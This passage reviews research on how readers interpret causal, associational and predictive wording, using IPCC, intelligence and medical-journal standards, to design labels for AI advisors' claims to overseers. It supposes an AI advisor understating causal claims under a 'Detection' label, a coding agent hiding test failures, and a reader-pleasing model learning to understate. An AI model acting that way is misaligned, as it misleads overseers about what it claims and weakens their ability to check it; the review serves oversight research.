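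Budescu and colleagues found no systematic differences in how readers interpreted sentences that used the same term. Readers apparently gave "likely" much the same meaning whether the sentence described ancient sea levels or attributed hotter nights to human influence. This is weak evidence about claim types, because the experiment wasn't designed to study them and used three sentences per term, but it gives no sign that readers discount causal claims without being prompted.

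People outside the United States also misread the IPCC's probability terms. Budescu, Por and colleagues tested 25 samples of people in 24 countries and 17 languages for *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*. They collected almost 11,000 valid responses, according to Budescu's summary in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (2016). In every sample, people read the terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. According to Fordham University, where Budescu works, the vast majority took "very likely" to mean around 70%.

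To test a remedy, the study let some participants consult the IPCC's table while reading the sentences and showed others the range inside each sentence, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". Including the range in the sentence brought people's estimates closer to the official meanings, helped them tell the terms apart, and made their interpretations more consistent across languages. It also doubled the share of correct interpretations for the most extreme terms.

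A definition therefore helps readers more beside the claim than in a separate table. The same is probably true for a word like "attribution", which has several everyday and technical meanings. But the participants were members of the public who saw the terms once. A supervisor who reads an advisor's notes every morning might learn the meanings from a table. The experiments also measured what people understood, not what they then decided.

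*Confident, likely, or both*, an analysis of three special reports that followed the IPCC's fifth assessment, notes criticism that IPCC authors applied the certainty scales inconsistently and that the distinctions between the scales remain unclear. It also finds that the use of confidence terms, which had already increased markedly in earlier reports, continued to increase. *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation* adds that confidence ratings often rest on expert judgment instead of a process that others could repeat. These criticisms concern the certainty scales, not the line between detection and attribution, but they suggest that a mark needs a test that two people could apply to the same sentence with the same result. "Could a recount refute this?" comes closer to such a test than "How good is the evidence?"

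### Intelligence: information, assumptions and judgments

In October 2002 the US intelligence agencies issued an estimate that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the invasion of 2003, inspectors found no stockpiles. Part of the nuclear case was that Iraq was buying high-strength aluminium tubes. The purchases were real, but most of the agencies judged that the tubes were for centrifuges to enrich uranium, and investigators later concluded that they were for rockets. Someone could make the same kind of mistake about a coding agent by correctly reporting what it did but wrongly claiming that it meant to hide failures.

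*Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* (McMahon, 2024) traces today's standards to the faulty estimate. In 2004 Congress required the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) to make someone responsible for the quality of finished analysis. This led to Intelligence Community Directive 203, first signed in 2007.

The current version, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), requires analysts to distinguish the information they used from their assumptions and judgments. It defines assumptions as suppositions that frame or support an argument, and judgments as conclusions drawn from information, analysis and assumptions. If an argument depends on an assumption, analysts should state it and explain what would follow if it proved wrong. Where appropriate, they should also name the signs that would change their judgment.

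Under this rule, "skipped tests rose from 40 to 70 per 1,000 runs" is information, while the stated cause and the April forecast are both judgments. The directive separates detection from attribution and prediction, but doesn't separate those two from each other. It also requires analysts to state their assumptions, which a claim-type label leaves out. The advisor's causal claim assumed that nothing else affecting skipped tests had changed in March, which was false because the tasks had become harder. An "Attribution" label would have alerted the supervisor that the claim was causal, but if the advisor had stated the assumption, the supervisor would have known to check for other changes in March.

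The directive also sets a seven-step scale of probability. Several of its terms are the same as the IPCC's, with different meanings:

| Term | Climate science | US intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Very likely | 90–100% | 80–95% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 55–80% |
| About as likely as not, or roughly even chance | 33–66% | 45–55% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 5–20% |

An intelligence analyst would call an event with a 40% chance "unlikely", while a climate scientist would call it "about as likely as not". An AI advisor that has learned from both kinds of report could use "unlikely" in either field's sense, and its reader couldn't tell which.

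Intelligence analysts are not allowed to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers could confuse how probable an event is with how good the evidence is. If an AI advisor added a claim-type label to these, readers would have three things to keep apart.

Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, tested scales based on how people ordinarily use probability words. Readers understood these better than the official scales of the IPCC, the US National Intelligence Council and UK Defence Intelligence. In the climate comparison, about 40% of Australian and British readers' interpretations fell within the new ranges, against 26% for the IPCC's. Part of the gain came from the new scale's wider ranges for extreme terms, which made a match more likely. The finding still favours words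 that readers already understand as the writer intends, so "cause not tested" might work better than "Attribution".

Each agency must review its own reports against the standards. ODNI also runs reviews across the agencies and reports the findings to Congress. That is more checking than the IPCC's scales or most journals' wording rules receive, but a report can meet the standards and still be wrong. McMahon credits this point to Welton Chang, who wrote about the agencies' analytic performance in 2012. One of the directive's nine tradecraft standards asks for accurate judgments, but a reviewer reading a new report usually can't tell whether its judgments are true. The reviewer can see whether the analysts stated their assumptions. An advisor that labelled every sentence correctly but named the wrong cause for the skipped tests would therefore pass much of such a review.

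### Could an AI system meet the intelligence standard?

McMahon, a US government intelligence analyst on a fellowship at Harvard's Belfer Center, worked out what an AI tool would have to do to meet two of the nine standards: separating information from assumptions and judgments, and analyzing alternatives.

To meet the first of these, the tool would have to mark exact quotations, describe events without interpreting them, and cite its source documents so that an analyst could recreate its findings. McMahon imagines a surveillance team following a suspected spy who drives through stop lights and goes the wrong way down a one-way street. A tool that reports only that the suspect drove "evasively" gives a judgment instead of the information. It should list what the driver did, then add that such driving may be an attempt to shake off surveillance, and cite a source for that. If a later report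 shows that somebody else was driving, the tool should revise its conclusion.

The tool would have to offer other plausible explanations, state the assumptions behind each, and explain why each is weaker than the main judgment. This would have helped with the skipped tests, since an advisor that had to name a rival explanation might have looked at how hard the tasks were.

McMahon thought AI tools might well meet these conditions, but reported no tests of them. The assessment dates from June 2024, and models have improved a great deal since. It is more useful as a list of what to test than as evidence of what AI can do.

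McMahon's larger concern was who is responsible for the analysis. The paper proposes adding a rule that analysts who use generative AI must rely on their own independent judgment and be able to explain their reasoning, evidence and confidence. Technical amendments to the directive have made its ombuds, who hears complaints about biased analysis, more independent and have required annual training, but neither change mentions AI. McMahon's rule would put the duty on the analyst, whereas a claim-type label, like developers' written rules for their models, puts it on the AI system. Analysts may struggle to fulfill that duty because, as McMahon concedes, people do not always know when an AI tool produced the findings they are working from.

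### Medicine: restricting causal words

*Covariate selection strategies and estimands* (Reinhammar and Waernbaum, 2025) reports that the *Journal of the American Medical Association* (JAMA) allows causal language only in reports of randomised trials, and that the *New England Journal of Medicine* does not allow it in observational studies. An editor can apply such a rule quickly because it depends on the study's design, not on the quality of the researchers' reasoning. But researchers do many observational studies because they want to know about a cause and can't run a trial, and they still have to find words for their results.

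*Consistency of causal claims in observational studies* (Olarte Parra, Bertizzolo and colleagues, 2021) examined all 60 studies published in *The BMJ* in 2018 that followed people over time and related an exposure to an outcome. Two reviewers independently judged whether each abstract made causal claims, and a third helped settle disagreements.

| Wording of the abstract | Studies | Share |
|---|---|---|
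| Consistently causal | 29 | 48% |
| Inconsistent | 12 | 20% |
| Consistently not causal | 19 | 32% |

Nine of the 12 inconsistent abstracts began with a question about association but ended with a causal conclusion. Some of these used the word "association" throughout but still recommended action, for instance that doctors should tackle the factors found. The other three began with a causal question but concluded only that there was an association.

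Of the 19 papers with cautious abstracts, 11 showed signs of a causal aim in the full text, either through methods designed to estimate causes or through discussion of confounders or biological mechanisms. The other eight, 13% of the 60 papers, showed no sign of a causal aim in either the abstract or the full text. The judgments about the full texts are less secure because the two reviewers divided the papers between them. The papers also came from one journal in one year, so they can't show how common the problem is elsewhere.

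Of the 12 inconsistent abstracts, 11 were already inconsistent at submission, and peer review did not fix them. In the twelfth, the stated aim changed from "impact" to "association" between submission and publication, but the methods for estimating an effect remained. The change made the abstract look more cautious, but readers could no longer tell what the authors were trying to find out.

Other fields have a similar record. Sargeant, O'Connor and colleagues (2022), in *Watch your language*, found causal wording in 172 of 200 observational studies of animals (86%). The share was 84% even among the 152 studies that appeared to seek only associations or predictions. They counted a study if causal wording appeared in any section, even softened by a word such as "might", so the figures include some fairly careful papers. They judged purpose by whether a study named a particular exposure and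 outcome of interest, which is a rough guide.

The term "risk factor" shows how a causal claim can get past a ban on causal words. It can mean something that predicts a disease, something associated with it, or something that causes it. Of 66 observational studies that Reinhammar and Waernbaum found in three leading families of medical journals from 2020 and 2021, 59 used the term in their text. Some authors gave it a causal meaning without announcing it, in one of three ways:

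- They applied it to a known cause, such as sugary snacks in a study of tooth decay.
- They treated it as a target for action. A study of people with multiple sclerosis found no significant association between their drug treatment and severe COVID-19, and concluded that this supported advice to continue treatment.
- They implied an order of cause and effect. One paper called planned caesarean birth a risk factor for a breathing problem in newborns, then stated that more such births would inevitably mean more affected babies.

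One researcher made these classifications, so others might sort some of the papers differently. A firmer finding is that only three of the 66 papers included a diagram of the assumed causes and effects. There may have been good reasons for the choice of variables to adjust for in the other papers, but readers couldn't check those reasons against stated causal assumptions.

An AI advisor under a similar ban could get around it in the same ways. If it couldn't write "caused", it could call the new reward setting "a risk factor for skipped tests" or "a key driver", or report an association and recommend restoring the old setting. Labelling any of these "Detection" would be underclaiming, because the supervisor would act on a causal claim without giving it the scrutiny it deserves. The advisor could do this without intending to deceive, because it has learned from a great deal of writing in which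 researchers do it out of habit. Careful wording may also help the advisor, since experiments suggest that it can make a study seem better.

This evidence doesn't show that patients fare worse when journals let authors write "effect". The closest test of wording, a randomised trial with press releases, measured news coverage rather than medical decisions. Supporters of a ban can fairly reply that the audits show weak enforcement, and that a strictly enforced ban would prevent some unjustified claims. But even a strictly enforced ban on words would have allowed the 11 abstracts that were worded cautiously although their studies had a causal aim.

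Olarte Parra and colleagues would rather have authors state a causal aim openly and explain how far the evidence falls short of it. For the skipped tests, that means replacing "linked to" with something like this: "Attribution, not tested: the new setting may have caused the rise, but the tasks also became harder in March, and nobody has compared the two settings on the same tasks."

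## Experiments on how readers take causal and non-causal wording

Nobody is known to have tested whether people who oversee AI systems would act differently after reading "Attribution, not tested: the new setting may have caused the rise" than after reading that the rise was "linked to" the new setting. But psychologists and statisticians have varied the wording of research findings, mostly about health and education, and measured how readers interpreted them. Nearly all of these experiments compare causal wording with the wording of association, so they are relevant to the distinction between detection and attribution but barely to prediction.

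### What readers understand by "linked to"

*How readers understand causal and correlational expressions used in news headlines* (Adams, Sumner and colleagues, 2017) reports four experiments in which people rated or ranked headlines by how far one thing caused the other. Readers distinguished only three levels of causal strength. They took "makes" and "increases" as the most causal, then "can make" and "can increase", then everything weaker. The weakest group included both "might cause" and "associated with". Readers did not consistently tell these two apart, although careful writers treat "might cause" as the stronger claim because only it raises the possibility of a cause.

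Many readers would therefore miss the difference if an advisor wrote "may have caused" for an untested attribution and "is associated with" for a detection. *Who is more likely to make causal claims in observational studies?* (2026) classes claims with "may" and "might" as correlational, partly because general readers struggle to tell them apart from correlational claims. This supports using labels, because a separate label could make the distinction clear when the verb does not.

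Readers also infer causes from sentences about things they have never heard of. Gershman and Ullman (2023), in *Causal implicatures from correlational statements*, showed people sentences with invented names, such as "Themaglin is associated with Pneuben", and asked which thing caused the other. People named the second thing as the cause in 77% of answers, although they knew nothing about either and should have split evenly. When the sentence mentioned a higher or lower risk or probability, as in "Themaglin is associated with a higher risk of Pneuben", between 82% and 94% of answers named the first thing instead.

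Those participants had to choose a direction, so the figures don't show how many of them believed there was a cause. In a further study, 100 people could instead answer that a third factor caused both things. Even then, participants gave plain "associated with" a causal reading in 47% of answers, and "the first causes the second" remained the usual answer for the sentences about risk. The third option was also a claim about causes, so people who didn't know had no way to say so.

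"The new setting is associated with a higher rate of skipped tests" follows the pattern that people most readily took as causal. *Causal language and statistics instruction* (Hill, Perrett and colleagues, 2024) explains why such sentences mislead, using the example of an online reading tool that "was associated with a 20-point decrease in test scores". The word "decrease" suggests that the same children would have scored higher without the tool, but the data only compare two groups. An advisor could avoid this by writing that 7% of runs under the new setting skipped a test, compared with 4% under the old one.

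Hill and colleagues also ran a randomised experiment with students in an introductory statistics course. The wording of a finding changed how confident the students were that it showed a cause, but the topic of the study mattered far more. Some findings seem to sound causal however they are phrased. A supervisor who already suspects the reward setting may read any mention of it as a causal claim.

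### Adding a reason

AI advisors usually offer a reason for the patterns they report, for instance that the new setting rewards speed. Myint, Leek and Jager (2018), in *Explanation of observational data engenders a causal belief about smoking and cancer*, tested the effect of adding a reason on students in an online data-analysis course, who had already learned Leek and Peng's six types of analysis. In January 2013, 20,257 students answered a quiz question about a random sample of people in which smoking and lung cancer were correlated. The researchers in the question claimed only that the two were related in the wider population, which made the analysis inferential. About half the students also read that the researchers thought the reason was carcinogens in smoke, such as arsenic and benzene.

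The course software could show only four answers at a time, so Myint and colleagues gave different students different sets. One set, shown to 5,088 students, offered inferential, causal, predictive and mechanistic. Among these students, 16.6% of those who read no explanation called the analysis causal, compared with 31.8% of those who read the explanation. In the two other groups that had "causal" as an option, each with about 5,000 students, the share was 14.5 and 15.8 percentage points higher with the explanation. When the course ran again in October, 437 students saw the same four answers as the first group, and the share was 14.3% without the explanation and 34.2% with it. In both courses, about 5% of the students who saw these four answers chose "predictive", with or without the explanation.

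The extra sentence described no new measurement, yet it nearly doubled the share of students who put the study in the wrong category. The students had just been taught the categories, as a supervisor would have to be before using claim-type labels. On a more hopeful reading, a short lesson can teach most people to sort a plain description, since 77% of students who saw no explanation picked the right type.

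Most students presumably knew that smoking causes lung cancer, so Myint and colleagues expect that a less familiar example would have produced a smaller effect. The students also had to identify the type of analysis, not say whether smoking causes cancer or what anyone should do about it. A student could reasonably think that researchers who propose a mechanism are interested in causes.

Labeling a whole paragraph "Detection" when it contains both the count of skipped tests and the remark about speed would mislabel the remark, so each sentence needs its own label. Separate labels may still not be enough, because the students who misclassified the study were reacting to one sentence among several, and a plausible explanation may affect how people interpret the count beside it. Myint and colleagues suggest following an explanation with a warning against reading it causally, but they did not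 test this.

### How cautious wording can shelter a causal message

Soft wording might still be useful if it made readers more careful. Alvarez-Vargas, Braithwaite and colleagues tested this in *Hedges, mottes, and baileys* (2023) with 142 people, mostly psychology faculty, postdoctoral researchers and PhD students. Each participant read summaries of two invented studies, one in causal and one in statistical wording. In one of the studies, which followed 10,516 children from kindergarten, the causal version said that better scientific reasoning "causes" a rise of 7 percentage points in the chance of going to college, and the statistical version said that it "predicted" the same rise. Both versions ended by recommending more and better science lessons for young children, which makes sense only if the relationship is causal.

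| Average rating out of 5 | Statistical wording | Causal wording |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of design and analysis | 3.24 | 2.80 |
| Support for the recommendation | 2.24 | 2.07 |

Alvarez-Vargas and colleagues analysed the ratings in four ways, with different rules about whose answers to include. Experts rated a study's quality 0.34 to 0.53 points higher, or 0.48 to 0.80 standard deviations, when it was described with the cautious verb. (The article's abstract gives the range as 0.34 to 0.80 standard deviations, but the 0.34 is in points.) Their support for the recommendation was also higher with the cautious verb, by 0.16 to 0.27 standard deviations, but this difference was statistically significant only in the analysis that used all the ratings. There was no sign that the cautious verb made experts more wary of advice that depended on a cause.

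The difference in quality ratings could be reasonable, because a study can be good enough to predict who will go to college but too weak to show why. One participant made a similar comment. That doesn't explain the difference in support for the recommendation, which depends on a causal effect whichever verb the summary uses. But readers supported the recommendation only weakly under either wording, so they were not badly misled. Alvarez-Vargas and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether readers were too harsh on the causal version, too generous to the other, or both.

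Many participants thought the cautious summary used explicitly causal language. When asked how many of the two summaries did so, 63 correctly answered one, 53 answered both, 11 answered neither and 15 gave no answer. More than half failed the check, and Alvarez-Vargas and colleagues suspect that many of the 53 took "predicts" to imply a cause. The gap in quality was widest, at 0.80 standard deviations, among the 55 people who passed this check and met the other conditions for inclusion. The sample came from social media and a mailing list. The experiment used only two topics and one substitute verb, so another phrase, such as "linked to", might have worked differently.

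The title refers to a type of medieval castle with a courtyard (the bailey), which was pleasant to live in but hard to defend, and a fortified mound (the motte) to retreat to. Grosz and colleagues had used the image for researchers who benefit from an interesting causal claim but fall back on an association when challenged. Underclaiming by an AI advisor would follow the same pattern. Suppose the advisor writes, under the label "Detection": "The new setting predicts more skipped tests. Teams that want fewer should restore the old one." If a supervisor restores the old setting and nothing improves, the advisor's developer can say that the note reported only an association.

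Alvarez-Vargas and colleagues blame a professional norm against causal words, combined with researchers' sincere belief that their work is relevant to causes, rather than deliberate deception. But their result counts against soft labels, because an honest "Attribution" could make a note look worse to readers than a misleading "Detection" would. A model rewarded for pleasing its readers would then learn to understate its claims.

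Alvarez-Vargas and colleagues want researchers who have a causal question to ask it openly and try to rule out other explanations. They oppose only replacing "predicts" with "causes", since that could produce bolder claims on the same evidence. They also suggest that journals require important limitations to appear in titles and abstracts, instead of in the middle of a long discussion.

### Are readers making a mistake?

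Seifert, Harrington and colleagues (2022), in *Causal theory error in college students' understanding of science studies*, treat inferring cause from correlation as an error. In a field study they describe, researchers approached people in restaurants with short accounts of research, and 63% drew causal conclusions from non-experimental data, about as often as from experiments. In their view, people fail to ask whether other causes could also explain the data.

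Seifert and colleagues tried to correct the error of treating a correlation as causal in a psychology course on research methods. Their ten-minute worksheet used a real case in which 20 US states began requiring a second algebra course at school after a study found that 84% of workers in the best-paid jobs had taken one. Of the 97 students who completed all three weekly sessions, 66% found the study convincing. The worksheet asked what else might explain the link between the course and well-paid jobs, and ended by explaining the mistake.

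| Average for 97 students | Before | Just after | A week later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound objections to a causal claim (0–4) | 1.25 | 1.56 | 1.58 |
| Different causal diagrams drawn (0–4) | 1.68 | 2.44 | 2.40 |
| Rated support for the claim (1–5) | 3.37 | 3.42 | 3.10 |

The students' objections improved at once, but their ratings did not fall until a week later. One student rated a study's support for its causal claim at 4 out of 5, but also wrote that a correlational study can't determine cause. Seifert and colleagues think that students may have used the scale to report that the evidence was consistent with the claim. For the same reason, an experiment on labels could miss a real change in understanding if readers were asked only "How well supported is this?" The course had no control group, so the improvement could have come from other lessons. The students may also have become more critical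 of every study, including good ones.

In *The rationality of inferring causation from correlational language*, Lassiter and Franke (2024) defend readers who make this inference. They describe a sign on lift doors at the University of Edinburgh that urges people to take the stairs and adds that active adults have greater cognitive function. The second statement reports a correlation, but it is a reason to take the stairs only if activity improves cognition. A reader who assumes that the sign's author is trying to be helpful will therefore conclude that the author means activity improves cognition. Lassiter and Franke argue that people draw similar conclusions whenever they work out why someone has mentioned a correlation.

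Lassiter and Franke's experiments with invented names support the idea that readers use such cues. When the wording was "A is associated with B", 68% of people took B to be the cause, compared with 30% for "A and B are associated". When the sentence called one of the two a drug, 88% to 89% took the drug to be the cause, wherever it appeared in the sentence. A cognitive bias toward seeing causes would not obviously depend on grammar in this way, though Lassiter and Franke accept that they can't rule one out. Opening with "Speaking of A" also did not shift answers as their theory predicted.

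They then tested whether these readings affect decisions. About 400 people, in two versions of the experiment, imagined a space colony that depended on a plant called xeliherb. They chose whether to grow it alone or with another plant, ralocrop. Some read that a high yield of xeliherb was "associated with" the presence of ralocrop. Others read that the colony's scientists got a high yield whenever they grew ralocrop too. People chose to grow both plants at similar rates after reading either report, with no credible difference in either version. Each report had only about 50 readers per version, so a modest difference could have gone undetected. The second report also didn't describe a randomised test, so a careful reader might have discounted it.

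The two groups of researchers studied different situations. Seifert and colleagues gave students a causal conclusion along with the weak evidence for it, and many accepted the conclusion, failing to spot the overclaiming. Lassiter and Franke gave readers a single sentence from a science team whose job was to help the colony, and the readers inferred what the team probably meant.

Whether a supervisor can reasonably read an AI advisor this way depends on how the advisor selects what to mention. A human engineer who brings up the reward setting has probably considered many other changes that week and thinks this one matters. An AI advisor may instead have compared 100 measures with every recent change and reported whichever pairs moved together. The supervisor's inference would be sensible with the engineer but unsafe with such an advisor, even if both wrote the same sentence.

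### Stating outright whether anyone tested the cause

Lassiter and Franke's colony story had two further reports, both of which stated the association. One then hinted at a confounder by mentioning that ralocrop grows only on particularly fertile ground. The other added that there was "no evidence" that growing ralocrop causes a better yield. Compared with the bare association, the hint did not credibly reduce the number of people who grew both plants. The "no evidence" statement did, but only in the version that mentioned a cost to growing the second plant. In the version without the cost, the estimated effect was in the same direction but less certain.

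The sentence about the skipped tests adds that "the tasks also became harder in March". An engineer may see that harder tasks could explain the rise, but the colony experiment suggests that other readers may not. The words "nobody has compared the two settings on the same tasks" may do more to keep readers from assuming that the change of setting caused the rise.

Seifert and colleagues describe an experiment in which Steffens and colleagues used something close to a claim-type label. Every health report stated whether its procedure allowed readers to rule out alternative explanations. Students rejected causal claims more often when the report said the procedure did not allow this. Seifert and colleagues object that these statements may make people seem better at spotting unsupported causal claims than they are. The objection is fair if the experiment is meant to measure unaided skill, but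 labels are meant to help readers. Because every report included a statement, however, the result doesn't show how much the statements helped.

Explicit warnings about causation can also make readers overcorrect. *Improving the teaching of "correlation does not equal causation" in Introductory Psychology* (2025) reports that students often conclude that a correlational study rules out any causal relationship. The slogan may be part of the reason, because a hurried student can misread "correlation does not mean causation" as "correlation means no causation". A supervisor could misread the label "Detection" in the same way and stop investigating a reward setting that is in fact the cause. "Cause not tested" seems less likely to be misread this way than "no evidence of a cause".

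*Claims of causality in health news* (Adams, Challenger and colleagues, 2019) reports a randomised trial of causal wording and statements about cause in press releases. Nine UK press offices sent the researchers 312 releases before publication, and the researchers randomly assigned each to one of four groups. For one group, they suggested matching the headline and main claims to the evidence, with "may" or "linked" for correlational studies and direct causal verbs for experiments. For another, they suggested adding a statement about cause, such as that an observational study can't show that wine caused the extra cancers. A third group got both suggestions, and a control group got an irrelevant synonym change. Press officers could refuse any suggestion. The researchers then examined 2,257 resulting news items.

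| Share of news items | By random assignment | By what the press release contained |
|---|---|---|
| Headline matches the evidence | 56% against 52% | 60% against 32% |
| Main claim matches the evidence | 62% against 60% | 67% against 39% |
| Includes a statement about cause | 15% against 10% | 20% against under 1% |

Only the comparison by random assignment is a fair test, and it gives little evidence of an effect. The difference in headlines was statistically significant but small, and came mainly from releases that got both suggestions. The other two differences could be due to chance. The comparison by content shows large differences, but it is not randomised. Press officers who write careful releases may also deal with more careful journalists, or with studies whose authors were already cautious.

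The randomised result was weak because many press officers had begun to write more carefully before the researchers suggested anything, so the groups ended up similar. About 40% of releases in the groups with suggested statements carried one, against 17% in the others. If a statement in the release raises its chance of appearing in a news item by 20 points, this 23-point gap between the groups' releases should produce a gap of about 5 points in the news, which is what the trial found. The trial is therefore consistent with a substantial effect, but would have needed a larger gap between the groups' releases to demonstrate it.

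In *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* (2020), Bratton, Adams and colleagues reported a similar, earlier change. The share of press releases that overstated causation fell from 28% in the first half of 2014 to 13% a year later, after a well-publicised article on the problem. The researchers caution that this before-and-after comparison can't show that the article caused the drop.

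Adams and colleagues found no sign that cautious wording reduces coverage, as press officers often fear it will. News outlets picked up 55% of releases whether or not the researchers had suggested matching the claims to the evidence. The trial measured what journalists wrote but did not test what their readers believed.

### A mark built into grammar

In some languages, speakers use grammar to mark how they know something. Turkish has two past-tense endings. Grammarians usually say that *-DI* suggests the speaker witnessed the event, and *-mIş* that the speaker inferred it or heard about it. If people use compulsory marks like these consistently, that would be encouraging for labels on AI advisors' claims.

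Karakaş and Şimşek (2026), in *Benchmarking Source-Sensitive Reasoning in Turkish*, asked 75 native speakers to complete sentences such as "According to the municipality's SMS alert, the water…" and "According to the lady next door, the water…". The information was second-hand in both cases, so the traditional description predicts the ending *-mIş* throughout. About 29% of answers used neither *-mIş* nor *-DI*. In the rest, speakers chose *-DI* 68% of the time when the source was trustworthy and 52% when it was not.

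The ending therefore varied with how far the speaker trusted the source, even though the kind of evidence stayed the same. Linguists disagree about whether *-DI* marks witnessing or is an ordinary past tense that often suggests it, and the experiment doesn't settle this. It also tested what people write, not what readers understand. But it raises the possibility that a marker for the kind of evidence will come to mark confidence instead. An AI advisor trained on human writing might likewise put "Detection" on any claim it rated as nearly certain, including claims about causes.

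Karakaş and Şimşek gave a larger set of 200 sentences to ten open language models, mostly small ones and many adapted for Turkish. When the models had to write the missing word, many answers were unusable, and the results varied with the instructions. Google's Gemma-3-27B did best, using *-DI* in 98.5% of usable answers for trusted sources and 88.9% for others. Orbita shifted significantly in the wrong direction. When the models only had to choose between two words, most shifted the right way, but no model's shift remained significant after correction for the number of models tested.

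The authors conclude that there is a clear gap between people and models, but the forced-choice results support this less well than the others. The best model there, a Turkish version of Gemma-2-9B, chose *-DI* 60% of the time for trusted sources and 44% for others, a difference as large as the human one. Its accuracy was 58%, counting *-DI* as correct for trusted sources and *-mIş* for the rest, and the human answers would also score 58% on that rule. The tasks differed, so this doesn't show that the model matched people, but a low score is weak evidence of a deficit when people also follow the rule loosely. These models are also far less capable than the leading ones of late 2026.

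### From readers to overseers

Unlike most of these participants, a supervisor has the logs, can ask the advisor questions, and has a reason to care about the answer. With repeated use, a supervisor could learn what the label "Attribution" means, or could stop noticing it. Research training alone probably won't solve the problem, given how psychologists responded to "predicts".

Supervisors also pass information on to managers. In the press-release trial, when a press release included a statement about cause, about one news item in five included one too. That figure may not apply to supervisors, since journalists have less room and different aims. Still, a supervisor could read and understand a label, then leave it out of the summary on which the manager acts. Putting the limit in the same sentence as the claim, as in "may have caused the rise, but nobody has tested this", might help keep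 it in the summary, since a person who copies the sentence copies the limit too.

Topic mattered much more than wording for Hill and colleagues' students, so an experiment with a single story about skipped tests could be misleading about labels in general. The experiment would also need some cases in which the suspected cause is right and others in which it is wrong. Otherwise, a label that made supervisors doubt every causal claim would look like a success.

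The largest gap in these experiments is that none of them tested whether readers take a real forecast, such as "the rate will reach 85", as evidence that the forecaster knows the cause. The word "predicts" appears in the experiments, but in its statistical sense, where one measurement helps to estimate another.

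## Experiments on how people rely on AI advice

We don't know whether overseers trust the three kinds of claim differently, because no known experiment keeps an AI advisor the same, varies whether it reports a pattern, gives a cause or makes a forecast, and measures what people then do. The closest evidence suggests that people learn how much to rely on an AI system if they soon find out whether it was right, and learn little otherwise. An overseer can check a detection claim by recounting the skipped tests and a prediction by waiting for April's figure, but will seldom find out whether the new reward setting caused the rise. Overseers are therefore probably worst at judging attribution claims, though this is an inference from experiments on other questions.

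In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) tabulate 18 studies of how people use AI systems that can give false answers. They note that people may doubt an answer because of something in it, such as a contradiction, or because they know that AI systems often get that category of content wrong. None of the studies varied the category. Their categories are things like citations and medical guidance, so the review is only indirect evidence that nobody has compared detection, attribution and prediction.

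A few studies come close to testing such labels. *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025) found that the type of health question did not affect how much people trusted the answer. This is weak evidence at best on whether the kind of claim affects trust, because questions about different health subjects can call for the same kind of claim.

*Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) examined how people respond when an AI system judges statements deceptive or truthful. When the system was very confident that a statement was deceptive, people's ratings differed from its rating by an average of 26 points if its accuracy was high and 40 if it was low. When it was equally confident that a statement was truthful, the gaps were 15 and 23 points. People's responses therefore depended on the verdict as well as on the system's confidence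 and accuracy. Both verdicts are the same kind of claim, but overseers may be similarly reluctant to accept a report that a coding agent is hiding failures.

*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier research suggesting that people are less willing to rely on algorithms for subjective tasks. If naming a cause seems more subjective than counting, people might discount an AI advisor's attribution claims without being prompted. But the article also cites evidence that people examine an AI system's reasoning less when they agree with its conclusion. A supervisor who already suspects the reward setting may therefore accept the attribution claim with little scrutiny.

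### Information aids and decision aids

Research on pilots and other operators has long compared types of automated help. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens divided automation into four stages, which *Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (2020) summarises as acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. An AI advisor that counts skipped tests acquires and analyses information. Explaining the rise and forecasting April's rate also count as analysis, because neither selects an action. The recommendation "Restore the old setting" belongs to the decision stage. The four stages therefore separate detection, attribution and prediction from recommendations, but not from one another.

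Faulty recommendations seem to do more harm than faulty information. *Evaluating Front-end & Back-end of Human Automation Interaction Applications* (2024) describes an experiment by Crocoll and Coury in which people whose imperfect aid gave only status information did better than those whose imperfect aid suggested decisions. Sarter and Schroeder found a similar result in a flight simulator. *Human Trust-based Feedback Control* adds that automated acquisition and analysis of information can improve on unaided performance even when only 70% reliable, while automated decisions depend more on users having the right level of trust. A likely reason is that a person with status information still has to work out what to do, and may notice an error while doing so.

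People may not notice this difference. *Evaluating Front-end & Back-end* also reports that people said they trusted decision automation more than information automation, and that they found the information more effort to use.

Attribution claims could act partly as recommendations, because naming a cause suggests a remedy. No experiment has tested this, but if it is right, a wrong attribution claim would do more harm than an equally wrong count.

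Faulty information can still do harm. Rovira and Parasuraman (2007), in *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller Performance*, studied an aid that warns of conflicts, meaning aircraft on course to come too close together. Controllers detected conflicts better and sooner with a reliable aid than by hand. Their performance fell significantly when the aid was imperfect, although they also felt more confident of managing without it. Controllers call this task "conflict detection", but the warning concerns something that has not happened yet, so the scheme here would label it "Prediction", which might confuse an overseer from that field.

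### Learning when an advisor is wrong

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), Jones, Wong and colleagues asked whether people stop relying on an AI advisor that keeps giving bad advice. Students answered 30 two-choice questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI model instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, the model argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the student, and the researchers recorded how often students gave in.

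| Share of students persuaded in the fifth conversation | Advisor always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure students, told the answers (123 students) | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Unsure students, not told (128 students) | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Confident students, told the answers | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| Confident students, not told | 38% | not tested | 48% |

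The first two rows come from separate experiments, in which the fifth question was one the student felt unsure about. The last two come from a third experiment with 420 students, some of whom received one-line hints instead of conversations. Here the fifth question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average, and the model argued for the wrong answer. Jones and colleagues randomly chose which of these students learned the right answers after each round. Among those who didn't, the difference between 38% and 48% could be due to chance.

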